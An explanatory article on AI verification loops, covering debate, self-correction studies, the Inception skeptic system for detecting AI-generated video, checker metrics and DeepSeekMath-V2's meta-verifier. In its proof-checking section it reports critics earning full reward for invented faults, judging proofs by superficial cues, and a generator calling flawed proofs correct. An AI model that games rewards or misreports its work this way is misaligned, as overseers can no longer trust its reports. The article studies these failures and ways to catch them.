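# Verification loops between AI agents: how critic agents check AI outputs, and when they raise or lower accuracy

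## What a verification loop is and why one model's own check is not enough

In a verification loop, AI agents criticise an output, test the criticism, and repeat until a stopping rule ends the process. An agent here is usually a large language model with a set of instructions, and several agents may run on the same model. Developers use these loops to check factual answers, mathematical proofs, computer code and plans before anybody relies on them. The idea is that a model may miss an error while writing but catch it when its only task is to look for errors. This works in some settings, but in others the checking has made the outputs worse.

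Suppose a user asks a language model about Krakatoa, a volcano in Indonesia. The model answers that the volcano exploded in August 1885 and that people heard it on the island of Rodrigues, about 4,800 kilometres away. The year is wrong, because the eruption took place in 1883. The distance is correct, although it sounds exaggerated. The agent that wrote this answer is called the *generator*.

A second agent, the *critic*, reads the answer and raises *objections*, each a separate claim that something in the output is wrong or suspect. Here it objects that the year looks wrong and that no sound could carry 4,800 kilometres. The *checker*, which can be a third agent or an ordinary computer program, decides whether each objection is valid. It looks up the eruption, finds that it happened in 1883 and confirms the objection to the date. It then finds the Royal Society's 1888 report, which records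 that the chief of police on Rodrigues heard what he took for distant gunfire, and dismisses the objection to the distance. The generator receives only the confirmed objection, so it changes the year and leaves the distance alone. The critic reads the new version and has no further objections, so the loop stops.

Correcting the year is a *rescue* because the loop turned something wrong into something right. If the checker had also confirmed the second objection, the generator would probably have deleted a true figure or replaced it with a more believable false one, which would be *damage*. A loop that fixed the year and spoiled the distance would have one rescue and one damage if we count single statements, but neither if we count whole answers, since the answer was wrong before and is wrong after. The checker can also return a third verdict, *undecided*, if its reference work has nothing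 on who heard the explosion.

The critic had a plausible reason to doubt both statements, so the checker had to look something up to separate the false one from the true one. Tying a verdict to a source passage or a computed result is called *grounding*, and many people who check one AI with another do without it. Woollacott's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (2026) describes the habit among UK business leaders, drawing on research by the company GWI. Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), a separate survey of more than 100 business users, found that the most common check was putting the same question to a different AI, which 37% had done in the previous 30 days, while 23% had recalculated a number from the source data. When Databox planted errors in a business summary, the people who recalculated caught nearly three times as many as those who asked a second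 AI. The sample is small and Databox sells analytics software, so the ratio deserves some caution.

### Two meanings of "external" and "internal"

Researchers use "external" and "internal" in two ways. In one, used in *Cognitive Inception* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the words describe what a critic looks at. The paper's system for recognising AI-generated video has an external critic, which sees the video, and an internal critic, which sees only the external critic's objections. In the Krakatoa case, an external critic would compare the answer with reference works, while an internal critic would check whether the conclusion follows from the generator's reasoning. The internal critic could catch a contradiction or an arithmetic error, but it would miss a wrong year in an otherwise coherent argument unless the model had learned the right year in training.

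Research on self-correction classifies feedback by its source. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) count any input from humans, other models, tools or knowledge sources as external feedback. They call self-correction *intrinsic* when a model reviews its own answer without any of these.

The two distinctions are independent. A model that rewatches a video and criticises its own first description is an external critic, because it examines the original material, but its self-correction is intrinsic. A model from another company that reads only the generator's reasoning is an internal critic, even though it supplies external feedback. External feedback is a broad category that includes both a failed software test and the opinion of a similar model, although the test is far better evidence. It is clearer to use "external" and "internal"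 only for critics and to call the signal "outside feedback".

### From debate to self-correction

AI safety researchers first proposed having AI systems find faults in each other as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Each system has an incentive to expose the weakest point in the other's argument, so the dispute narrows to a question the judge can decide, even if the judge could not solve the original problem.

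The proposal had little evidence behind it at the time, only results from complexity theory and one basic experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Debate in natural language with human judges had not yet been tested. The theory also assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system can do on large problems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many.

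*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "debate" in a second sense, for an exchange between several copies of one model with no human judge. Each copy answers a question independently, then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 73.8% on biographies of computer scientists and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. When a single copy reviewed its own answers, accuracy on MMLU fell to 57.7%, but the size of that fall is uncertain because the margins of error are about five points either way.

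Every agent in this procedure both generates answers and criticizes the others' answers, and no separate checker tests whether a criticism is right before the other agents act on it. The copies usually converge on an answer, and their agreement is used in place of a checker's verdict. Du and colleagues did find cases in which the exchange led the copies to the right answer even though all of them had started with a wrong one.

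Huang and colleagues then asked where the reported gains from self-correction came from. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and use the review to answer again. In one version, copied from earlier studies, the experimenters stopped the process as soon as an answer matched the known solution. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

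| Model and test | First answer | With known solutions | One review, no help | Two reviews, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

When known solutions are used to keep right answers out of review, the model can only change wrong answers, so review can't lower accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, learning that the first choice was wrong also rules out an option. Without the known solutions, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K than wrong answers to right ones. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options tend to look somewhat relevant, and Huang and colleagues think the request for a review pushed the model towards picking a different one. The GPT-4 figures are based on 200 questions per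 test, so a two-point drop there means four questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA, measured over 1,221 questions, is far too large to be noise.

They also repeated the debate experiment on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, where Du and colleagues had used 100. Debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% after two rounds, against 76.7% for a single answer. But the two rounds required nine model responses, and a plain majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Du and colleagues had compared debate with a vote over only three answers. Extra attempts raise accuracy on their own, so an improvement over a single answer is weak evidence that the criticism helped, and a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of responses.

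Later work narrowed the negative finding. A 2024 critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback exists, and that large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples) can enable it. Without either, results vary. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.0% to 78.1% when the small model Llama3-8B reviewed its answers, but fell from 93.6% to 92.1% when GPT-4 Turbo did the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 81.3% to 84.0% in their tests, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 got slightly worse.

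The wording of the request may explain much of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues simply asked the question again. When they switched to a prompt that pressed Llama3-8B to find errors, the model kept 77.7% of its right answers, down from 91.7%, and corrected 47.9% of its wrong ones, up only slightly from 44.9%. All of these models are now old, and their scores are no guide to current ones, but the results show that asking a model to find errors can change its answers without giving it any new information about which ones are wrong.

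### Measuring a checker

An experiment on a verification loop needs a score that separates good judgement from indiscriminate suspicion, and overall accuracy does this poorly. Suppose a critic flags 100 claims as suspicious, of which 80 are false and 20 are true, and two checkers review them. Checker A wrongly marks some true claims as false and some false claims as true. Checker B marks every claim as false, so it is 80% accurate without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

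| | A marks false | A passes | B marks false | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 false claims | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 true claims | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0 |

Checker A judges 76 out of 100 claims correctly. Checker B calls every claim false and gets 80 right, because 80 of the claims are false. B has the higher accuracy, but its verdicts don't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones.

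*Precision* is the share of a checker's "false" verdicts that are correct: 60 of 64 for A, or 94%, and 80 of 100 for B. *Recall* on faulty items, also called the *detection rate*, is the share of those items, here false claims, that the checker finds, which is 75% for A and 100% for B. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly marks as faulty, which is 20% for A and 100% for B.

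Several measures combine these numbers into one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low unless both are reasonably high. When F1 is computed only for the false claims, B still scores higher, 0.89 to 0.83, because F1 doesn't count the true claims a checker passes. *Macro F1* includes them by averaging the F1 scores for the false claims and the true claims. B scores zero on the true claims, so its macro F1 is 0.44, compared with 0.70 for A. *Balanced accuracy* averages the recall on each class, which gives A 0.775 and B exactly 0.50, the expected score from tossing a coin.

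Real models do behave like checker B. Zhao and colleagues used a test set of real and AI-generated videos, and the model Video-LLaVA labelled every video as AI-generated when asked directly. Its recall was 1.00 on the generated videos and 0.00 on the real ones, with an accuracy of 0.50 and a macro F1 of 0.33. If nine tenths of the videos had been AI-generated, the same useless behaviour would have given an accuracy of 0.90.

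Precision has its own weakness, because it depends on how common errors are. If checker A keeps the same detection and false alarm rates on an ordinary report with 1,000 claims, 40 of them false, it finds 30 of the false claims but also flags 192 true ones. Its precision drops from 94% to about 14%, while its balanced accuracy stays the same. A checker that does well on a list of suspicious claims can therefore produce mostly false alarms when it checks every claim in a report.

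In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4 Sonnet look for faulty cells in 100 data tables, first alone and then with a critic that challenged its findings. With the critic, precision (the share of flagged cells that were faulty) rose from 0.279 to 0.685, and recall (the share of faulty cells that were flagged) rose from 0.172 to 0.441. F1, which combines the two, rose from 0.191 to 0.465. Because both precision and recall rose, the gain did not come just from flagging more or fewer cells. The pair still missed more than half of the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar gain, but it had little to do with criticism. Working alone, the model had scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because its output was not in a readable format. With stricter formatting instructions, its F1 alone rose from 0.078 to 0.374, and the advantage of adding a critic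 shrank to 0.014.

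## A complete design: two skeptics and a tree of undecided objections

Zhao and colleagues' *Cognitive Inception* describes Inception, a complete verification loop in which an external and an internal critic work together. Undecided objections go back for more evidence, and a fixed rule turns the verdicts into a decision. The system judges images and videos, not written answers, and it has no generator to send work back to, so its scores don't show how well a similar loop would catch errors in a report or a proof. A developer could still reuse the design by giving the first agent an answer and its sources instead of a video and keeping the rest.

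### What an instruction to doubt changes

GPT-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model behind Inception's main results, tends to judge videos to be real. Zhao and colleagues tested it on the hard test set from *AEGIS* (Li, Zhang and Zhou, 2025), a collection of real and AI-generated videos. The set has 218 real clips and 218 clips from the commercial generators Sora and KLing. When they asked GPT-4o about each clip without further instructions, it recognised 99% of the real ones but only 19% of the generated ones. When they told it to doubt the video, it identified more of the relevant visual evidence, and a larger share of what it mentioned was relevant, but it called nearly every clip fake.

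To measure what GPT-4o noticed, Zhao and colleagues compared the visual elements in its reasoning with those in the reference explanation that comes with each AEGIS video. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, listed the elements in both texts. Suppose the reference mentions a warped hand, a flickering sign, a missing shadow and an over-smooth wall, and GPT-4o mentions five elements, including three of those four. Its recall on visual elements is then 3/4 and its precision is 3/5.

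The reference explanations are a weak standard, though. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, the correct label for each video and had it explain that label from the visual content. A model told that a video is fake can give a plausible reason whether or not the defect is there. A higher score means closer agreement with explanations from a model that is related to GPT-4o and was given the answer. This is some evidence of better observation, but much weaker evidence than a person confirming the defects would provide.

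Zhao and colleagues compare the model's trust to the human habit of believing things by default. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found a similar tendency in text models such as Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, which tended to label texts as truthful under simple prompts. The human habit is less certain for video. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) had 87 people judge 36 clips and reported a consistent bias towards assuming that they were synthetic. However, the viewers recognised 64% of the real clips and, on average, 57% of the generated ones, so they answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time, which doesn't show much bias in either direction.

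It is also unclear whether the doubt itself helped GPT-4o notice more, because a skeptical prompt usually includes an instruction to look carefully, and that instruction may be what helps. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) tested the two separately on 6,400 computer-generated puzzles with exact answers. Six small models received wording that expressed self-doubt, a plain instruction to check the answer, both, or neither. When the models were not asked to show their reasoning, self-doubt alone raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by 12.1 percentage points. The checking instruction alone raised it by 15.0 points, and adding self-doubt to that instruction raised it by only another 0.6, which could be chance.

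With Phi 3.5 Mini, by contrast, self-doubt alone lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, but combining it with checking raised accuracy 5.3 points above checking alone. These models were doubting their own answers, whereas GPT-4o was doubting a video, so the numbers don't carry over. Inception's experiments still share the design problem, because they compare a skeptical agent with a neutral one. Adding a third agent, told to list visual defects with no mention of doubt, would help show which part of the prompt matters.

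The shift towards "fake" is easier to explain, since the wording of a request often changes how readily a model flags something. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models review identical code with alarming or reassuring descriptions of the task, the code's author or an earlier scan. Recall and the false alarm rate rose or fell together by nearly equal amounts, while precision stayed almost the same. Models often changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable without finding the actual vulnerability.

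AI systems that grade other models' responses react similarly. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), longer and more detailed prompts cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, although accuracy remained comparable. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that a more lenient rubric flipped between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, nearly always from unsafe to safe. Judges should respond when the standard changes, but a prompt that only tells a model to be suspicious also changes the standard, without specifying how strict to be.

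### The two agents and their rules

Inception keeps the instruction to doubt the image or video and adds a second agent to sort the resulting objections. The *External Skeptic* follows that instruction as it examines the image or video, and returns a list of objections. The *Internal Skeptic* does the checker's work using only those objections. In the main version, the External Skeptic is GPT-4o and the Internal Skeptic is o3-mini, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning.

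The Internal Skeptic marks each objection as valid (1), invalid (−1) or undecided (0). Zhao and colleagues call the third verdict *epochē*, the ancient Greek skeptics' word for suspending judgement. An undecided verdict includes a missing condition, a fact that would help settle the matter. If the objection is that two shadows point in different directions, the missing condition might be whether the scene has a second light source.

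That condition becomes a new prompt for the External Skeptic, which examines the video again and returns further objections. These are the children of the undecided one, and the Internal Skeptic judges them in turn. Only undecided objections grow children, so the tree extends where the two agents have not yet settled something. Four rules turn the tree into a decision:

- An objection is valid if the Internal Skeptic marks it as valid, or marks any objection below it as valid.
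- An undecided objection becomes invalid if everything below it turns out invalid.
- The tree has at most N levels, with N = 3 in the experiments. An objection that is still undecided at the last level counts as invalid.
- The system calls the item AI-generated if at least M first-level objections are valid. With GPT-4o, M = 1.

The External Skeptic raises k first-level objections, whose final verdicts are v₁ to vₖ. If m is the number of these verdicts equal to 1, the system answers "AI-generated" when m ≥ M.

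A single valid objection anywhere in a branch upholds the first-level objection above it, which is dismissed only if the whole branch fails. Each extra objection adds another chance of upholding the first-level objection by mistake, so false alarms can increase as the tree grows. The depth limit has the opposite effect, because it resolves any remaining doubt in favour of "real".

The Internal Skeptic can reject an objection that would prove little even if it were true, such as a complaint about slight blur. But it reads only text, so it can't catch an objection that misdescribes the video. If the External Skeptic reports a sixth finger that isn't there, the objection still looks convincing.

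A version for written answers would have the same gap. In the Krakatoa example, a checker that saw only the objection "no sound could carry 4,800 kilometres" might well uphold it. An undecided verdict would work better, because the missing condition would be whether anyone on Rodrigues recorded the sound, and the critic would then go back to the historical records to find out.

### One tree worked by hand

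In an invented example with N = 3 and M = 1, a clip shows a reporter standing on a street at night. The External Skeptic raises three objections, A, B and C. The Internal Skeptic dismisses A at once but leaves B and C undecided, so each of those gets child nodes in the tree.

| Objection | Level | Verdict | Reason or missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The reporter's fingers are blurred | 1 | −1 | Moving hands blur in real footage |
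| B. Two shadows point in different directions | 1 | 0 | Is there a second light source? |
| B1. No second lamp is in view | 2 | 0 | Could there be a light outside the frame? |
| B1a. Both shadows have equally sharp edges | 3 | 0 | Still undecided at the last level |
| B2. The reporter's shadow keeps walking after the reporter stops | 2 | 1 | Ordinary lighting would not do this |
| C. The letters on a shop sign change | 1 | 0 | Is the sign an electronic display? |
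| C1. The letters glow and scroll unevenly | 2 | −1 | Cameras often record electronic signs this way |

The calculation runs from the bottom up. B1a is undecided at the depth limit and counts as invalid, which makes B1 invalid. B2 is valid, so B is valid even though B1 is not. C's only child, C1, is invalid, so C is invalid too. Only one of the three first-level objections is valid, so m = 1 and the system labels the clip AI-generated.

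The same tree would have produced the answer "real" with M = 2. If the Internal Skeptic had rejected B2, m would have been 0 and the answer would also have been "real". The decision therefore depends on one verdict out of seven, and that verdict depends on whether the External Skeptic described the shadow correctly.

### Removing one skeptic at a time

Zhao and colleagues ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a system, to test what each agent contributes. Without the External Skeptic, a neutral agent describes the video and the Internal Skeptic questions that description. Without either skeptic, GPT-4o answers directly. The table shows the results on the AEGIS hard set.

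| Version | Recall, real videos | Recall, generated videos | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skeptic | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| External Skeptic only | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Internal Skeptic only | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The result for the External Skeptic alone is almost predictable from the design. An agent told to doubt will nearly always find something to object to, and this version has no way to dismiss a bad objection.

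The version with only the Internal Skeptic suggests that adding o3-mini doesn't by itself explain the full system's improvement over the baseline, which uses only GPT-4o. In that version, o3-mini worked with a neutral agent, and accuracy on AEGIS was three points lower than with GPT-4o alone. That difference is about 13 clips and could be chance, but the same combination also scored below GPT-4o alone on both of the other test sets. On AEGIS, at least, the gain appeared only when o3-mini had skeptical objections to work on.

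The full system caught about 122 of the 218 generated videos, up from about 41, and wrongly flagged about 17 real ones, up from two or three. That is a good tradeoff on a test set with equal numbers of real and generated clips, and a 15-point gain in accuracy on 436 clips is too large to be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the full system was more accurate on items where the Internal Skeptic had judged more objections to be definitely valid or invalid. Accuracy did not rise with the number of definite verdicts when a neutral agent replaced the External Skeptic. They take this as evidence that the skeptical objections improve the reasoning. But they did not assign the number of verdicts at random, so items with many settled objections may simply have been easier to judge.

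*GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that the choice of hard videos for the test set depended on the judgement of a single model, Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues' description of AEGIS suggests that this criticism applies to the training and validation sets instead. They used Qwen2.5-VL to discard easy fakes from the pool that supplied those two sets, and they filtered the Sora and KLing videos in the hard set by hand.

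### A clear gain on video and a doubtful one on images

Zhao and colleagues also tested Inception on a second collection, *Forensics-Bench* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which has 63,292 multiple-choice questions about real and forged media, 46,358 of them about forgeries. Zhao and colleagues describe the items as videos, but the collection also includes still images and other formats. They used material that was either entirely real or entirely synthetic, and for images they drew a random tenth of the real-or-fake questions.

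In the table, "step by step" means the model reasoned in steps before answering, without any skeptics. The Qwen version of Inception uses Qwen2.5-VL 72B as the External Skeptic and the text model Qwen-Plus as the Internal Skeptic.

| Model and material | Method | Recall, real | Recall, generated | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, video | Direct answer | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
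| | Step by step | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| | Inception | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, images | Direct answer | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | Step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Inception | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, video | Direct answer | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| | Step by step | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | Inception | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, images | Direct answer | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
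| | Step by step | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| | Inception | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Inception did best with GPT-4o on video. Accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.88 because the system detected far more generated videos, while its recall on real videos fell by only three points. It also beat step-by-step prompting by ten points, although it needs several model calls per video.

On images, accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but recall on real images fell from 0.98 to 0.51, so the system called about half of them fake. Accuracy still rose because roughly 70% of the test images were generated. In the ablation, the External Skeptic alone called every image fake and reached an accuracy of 0.70. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.77 with a direct answer to 0.685 with Inception. Macro F1 was 0.70 for Inception and 0.72 for step-by-step prompting.

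Inception would be less accurate than GPT-4o's direct answers on a collection where most images are real. Suppose a picture editor receives 900 real images and 100 generated ones, and both methods keep the recall they had on the test set. GPT-4o's direct answers would flag 18 real images and catch 56 generated ones, while Inception would flag 441 real images and catch 86 generated ones. Accuracy would drop from about 94% to about 55% with Inception, even though it appeared to improve results on the test set.

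Qwen showed the same trade-off. Its accuracy on images rose from 0.40 to 0.73, the largest gain in the table, but its recall on real images fell from 1.00 to 0.36, so balanced accuracy rose only from 0.58 to 0.615. On video, balanced accuracy rose more, from 0.59 to 0.69, but the system still mistook more than a third of the real videos for fakes.

### How Zhao and colleagues chose M and reported the gains

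The threshold M is the number of valid objections needed to condemn an item. Zhao and colleagues report that M = 1 was optimal for GPT-4o throughout, and that the best values for Qwen were 2 on video and 1 on images. They don't say which data they used to find these values. AEGIS has a separate validation set of 2,730 videos for such choices, but they don't mention using it in their description of the experiments.

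If the threshold M was chosen using test results, the published scores are somewhat too high. The effect is probably small for GPT-4o, which used the same value in every test. It is a bigger concern for Qwen, which used different values for videos and images. Choosing M for the highest accuracy would also tend to give a low threshold on the image set, where most items are generated and false alarms on real images reduce accuracy relatively little.

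Zhao and colleagues report their gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the changes in the scores. The "25% improvement" in accuracy on AEGIS is a rise from 0.59 to 0.74, or 15 percentage points, and the 42% improvement in macro F1 is a rise from 0.52 to 0.73. The 83% improvement for Qwen on images is a rise of 33 points.

The baselines aren't consistent either. For GPT-4o on the Forensics-Bench videos, Zhao and colleagues report gains of 13% in accuracy and 21% in macro F1 over the GPT-4o baseline. The accuracy figure matches a comparison with step-by-step prompting, while the F1 figure matches a comparison with the direct answer. Measured against the direct answer, the accuracy gain would be larger, at 19%.

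### Better judgement or a lower threshold

When GPT-4o answers directly, it misses most fakes because it rarely labels a video fake. Inception might improve on this by telling real videos from generated ones more reliably, or by telling them apart equally well but flagging videos on less evidence. Either change can raise accuracy, but the second may be possible without any skeptics.

Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to AI systems that accept or reject recommendations, has a separate measure for each. Let H be the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Then

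d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the system separates the two kinds better, and a lower c means that it flags more readily.

On the AEGIS hard set, direct answers have H = 0.19 and F = 0.01, so d′ is about 1.45 and c about 1.60. For Inception, H = 0.56 and F = 0.08, so d′ is about 1.56 and c about 0.63. Inception flags videos much more readily but tells the two kinds apart about as well as direct answers do. The small difference in d′ isn't meaningful, because the false alarm rate for direct answers comes from two or three clips.

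Results on the other tests are mixed. With GPT-4o on the Forensics-Bench videos, d′ rises from 1.77 for direct answers to 2.40 for Inception, which suggests a real improvement in judgement. But step-by-step prompting has a higher d′, about 2.8 or more, because it flagged almost no real videos. On images, d′ falls by half, from 2.20 to 1.11. With Qwen, Inception has a lower d′ than step-by-step prompting on both videos and images. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width, and it becomes unstable when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

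They do suggest that Inception should be compared with GPT-4o at an adjusted threshold. If one could move GPT-4o's threshold freely, a d′ of 1.45 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.77 on the AEGIS hard set, slightly above Inception's 0.74. But a model that answers only "real" or "fake" has no visible threshold to move. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking for a graded score and choosing the threshold oneself, because comparing two judges at their default settings doesn't show which one discriminates better.

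*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) partly tests that idea with a newer and harder benchmark. It uses 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events, along with fakes that nine generators produced from the same first frames. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught only 2.9% to 4.4% of the fakes, depending on the prompt, and recognised more than 99% of the real clips. It therefore leaned towards answering "real" even more than GPT-4o did, though the two models were tested on different videos.

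When Liang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a rating as well as a verdict, it rated the fake higher than the matching real clip about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings contained some information that the verdicts did not use, but the signal was weak, so a better threshold could improve accuracy only modestly. Even the most accurate model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of only about 63%.

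The same experiments show that a skeptical prompt would be hard to transfer between models. When Liang and colleagues replaced a plain real-or-fake question with one that also asked for scores on several visual aspects, the share of fakes caught by the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B rose from 19.7% to 97.8%. With the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the share fell from 85.2% to 5.5%. Anyone who copies Inception's design for another model would have to choose both the wording and M again, using labelled examples kept out of the final test.

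## Checking the objections before acting on them

Inception's Internal Skeptic rejects weak objections before they can affect the verdict on a video. Critics of mathematical proofs need a similar check. A critic can be right that a proof fails but point to a valid step as the error. A generator that accepts the objection will then rewrite that step and leave the actual error in place. Training can encourage this, because the critic's overall verdict is the easiest thing to reward, and a critic can often get it right without finding the error.

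### Full marks for an invented fault

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how this happens. Their model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and also checks them. As a critic, it reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a broadly sound one with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and at first the critic's reward depended on how closely it matched them:

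R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the critic's score and s is the mathematicians' score. Another factor, R_format, was 1 if the response had the required form and 0 otherwise. The reward was the product of the two factors.

Neither factor depends on whether the reported faults exist. Suppose the fourth step of a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the mathematicians gave the proof a score of 0. One critic reports the division and gives a score of 0. Another wrongly objects to the second step and also gives a score of 0. Both critics earn the full reward of 1.

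The second critic could have guessed that the proof was bad from its appearance. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of guessing on 292 proofs with human labels. A simple rule called a proof correct only if the problem didn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contained three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs often separated sections with hyphens. A critic that learns cues like these from its training data can use them to judge a proof, then list any faults that sound plausible.

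### Meta-verification

Shao and colleagues added a second model to check the critiques, which they call a *meta-verifier*. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the critic's score. To train it, mathematicians rated a set of critiques at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier earned more reward the closer it came to their ratings. Its own ratings then became a third factor in the critic's reward:

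R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

A critique gets an R_meta of 0 if all the faults it reports are spurious, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are genuine. The 1 drops to 0.5 if the critique describes something inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit the faults. Because the factors multiply, a critic can't make up for an invented fault by getting the score right. The table shows the results for the proof with the faulty division, assuming that every critique has the required form.

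| Critique of a proof that deserves 0 | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the division, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fatal error, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports the division and an invented error, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only a real but trivial slip, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports no faults, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

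In the last row, a critique that missed a fatal error gets the top rating from the meta-verifier by design. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must accept a critique that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Its job is to catch invented faults, and R_score covers missed ones. R_score doesn't catch every omission, though. If a proof deserves 0.5 because of two small slips, a critic that reports only one of them and gives 0.5 still earns the full reward because the score is right, but a generator working from the critique would fix only the reported slip.

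After this training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the critic's scores were as accurate as before. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen no difference between the two critics. However, the critic had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the gain could come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly and a mathematician would not. Blind ratings by mathematicians, before and after the training, would be much better evidence.

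Shao and colleagues used the same idea to make the generator assess its own work more accurately. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the self-assessment, which had to match the critic's score and satisfy the meta-verifier. A failed proof earns 0.24 if the generator accurately describes its faults, and nothing if it claims the proof is correct.

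### Finding a fault and confirming one

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for mathematicians to find, and labelling new proofs by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues replaced the hand labelling with this procedure:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines each critique that reports a fault m times. The critique counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
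3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no critique's faults survive checking, the proof gets 1. Any other proof goes to a human expert or is thrown away.

In an invented example with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, five critiques find nothing, two give the proof 0 and one gives it 0.5. The meta-verifier checks the last three critiques five times each, for 15 checks in total. If it confirms both of the critiques that gave 0, the proof gets 0. If it confirms only one of them, the case is too uncertain to label automatically. This procedure did all the labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks "aligned well with expert judgments", but give no figure.

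Researchers expected checking objections before acting on them to work for two reasons. More critiques make it more likely that at least one points to a real flaw. Checking a reported flaw is also easier than finding one, and models need fewer examples to learn it.

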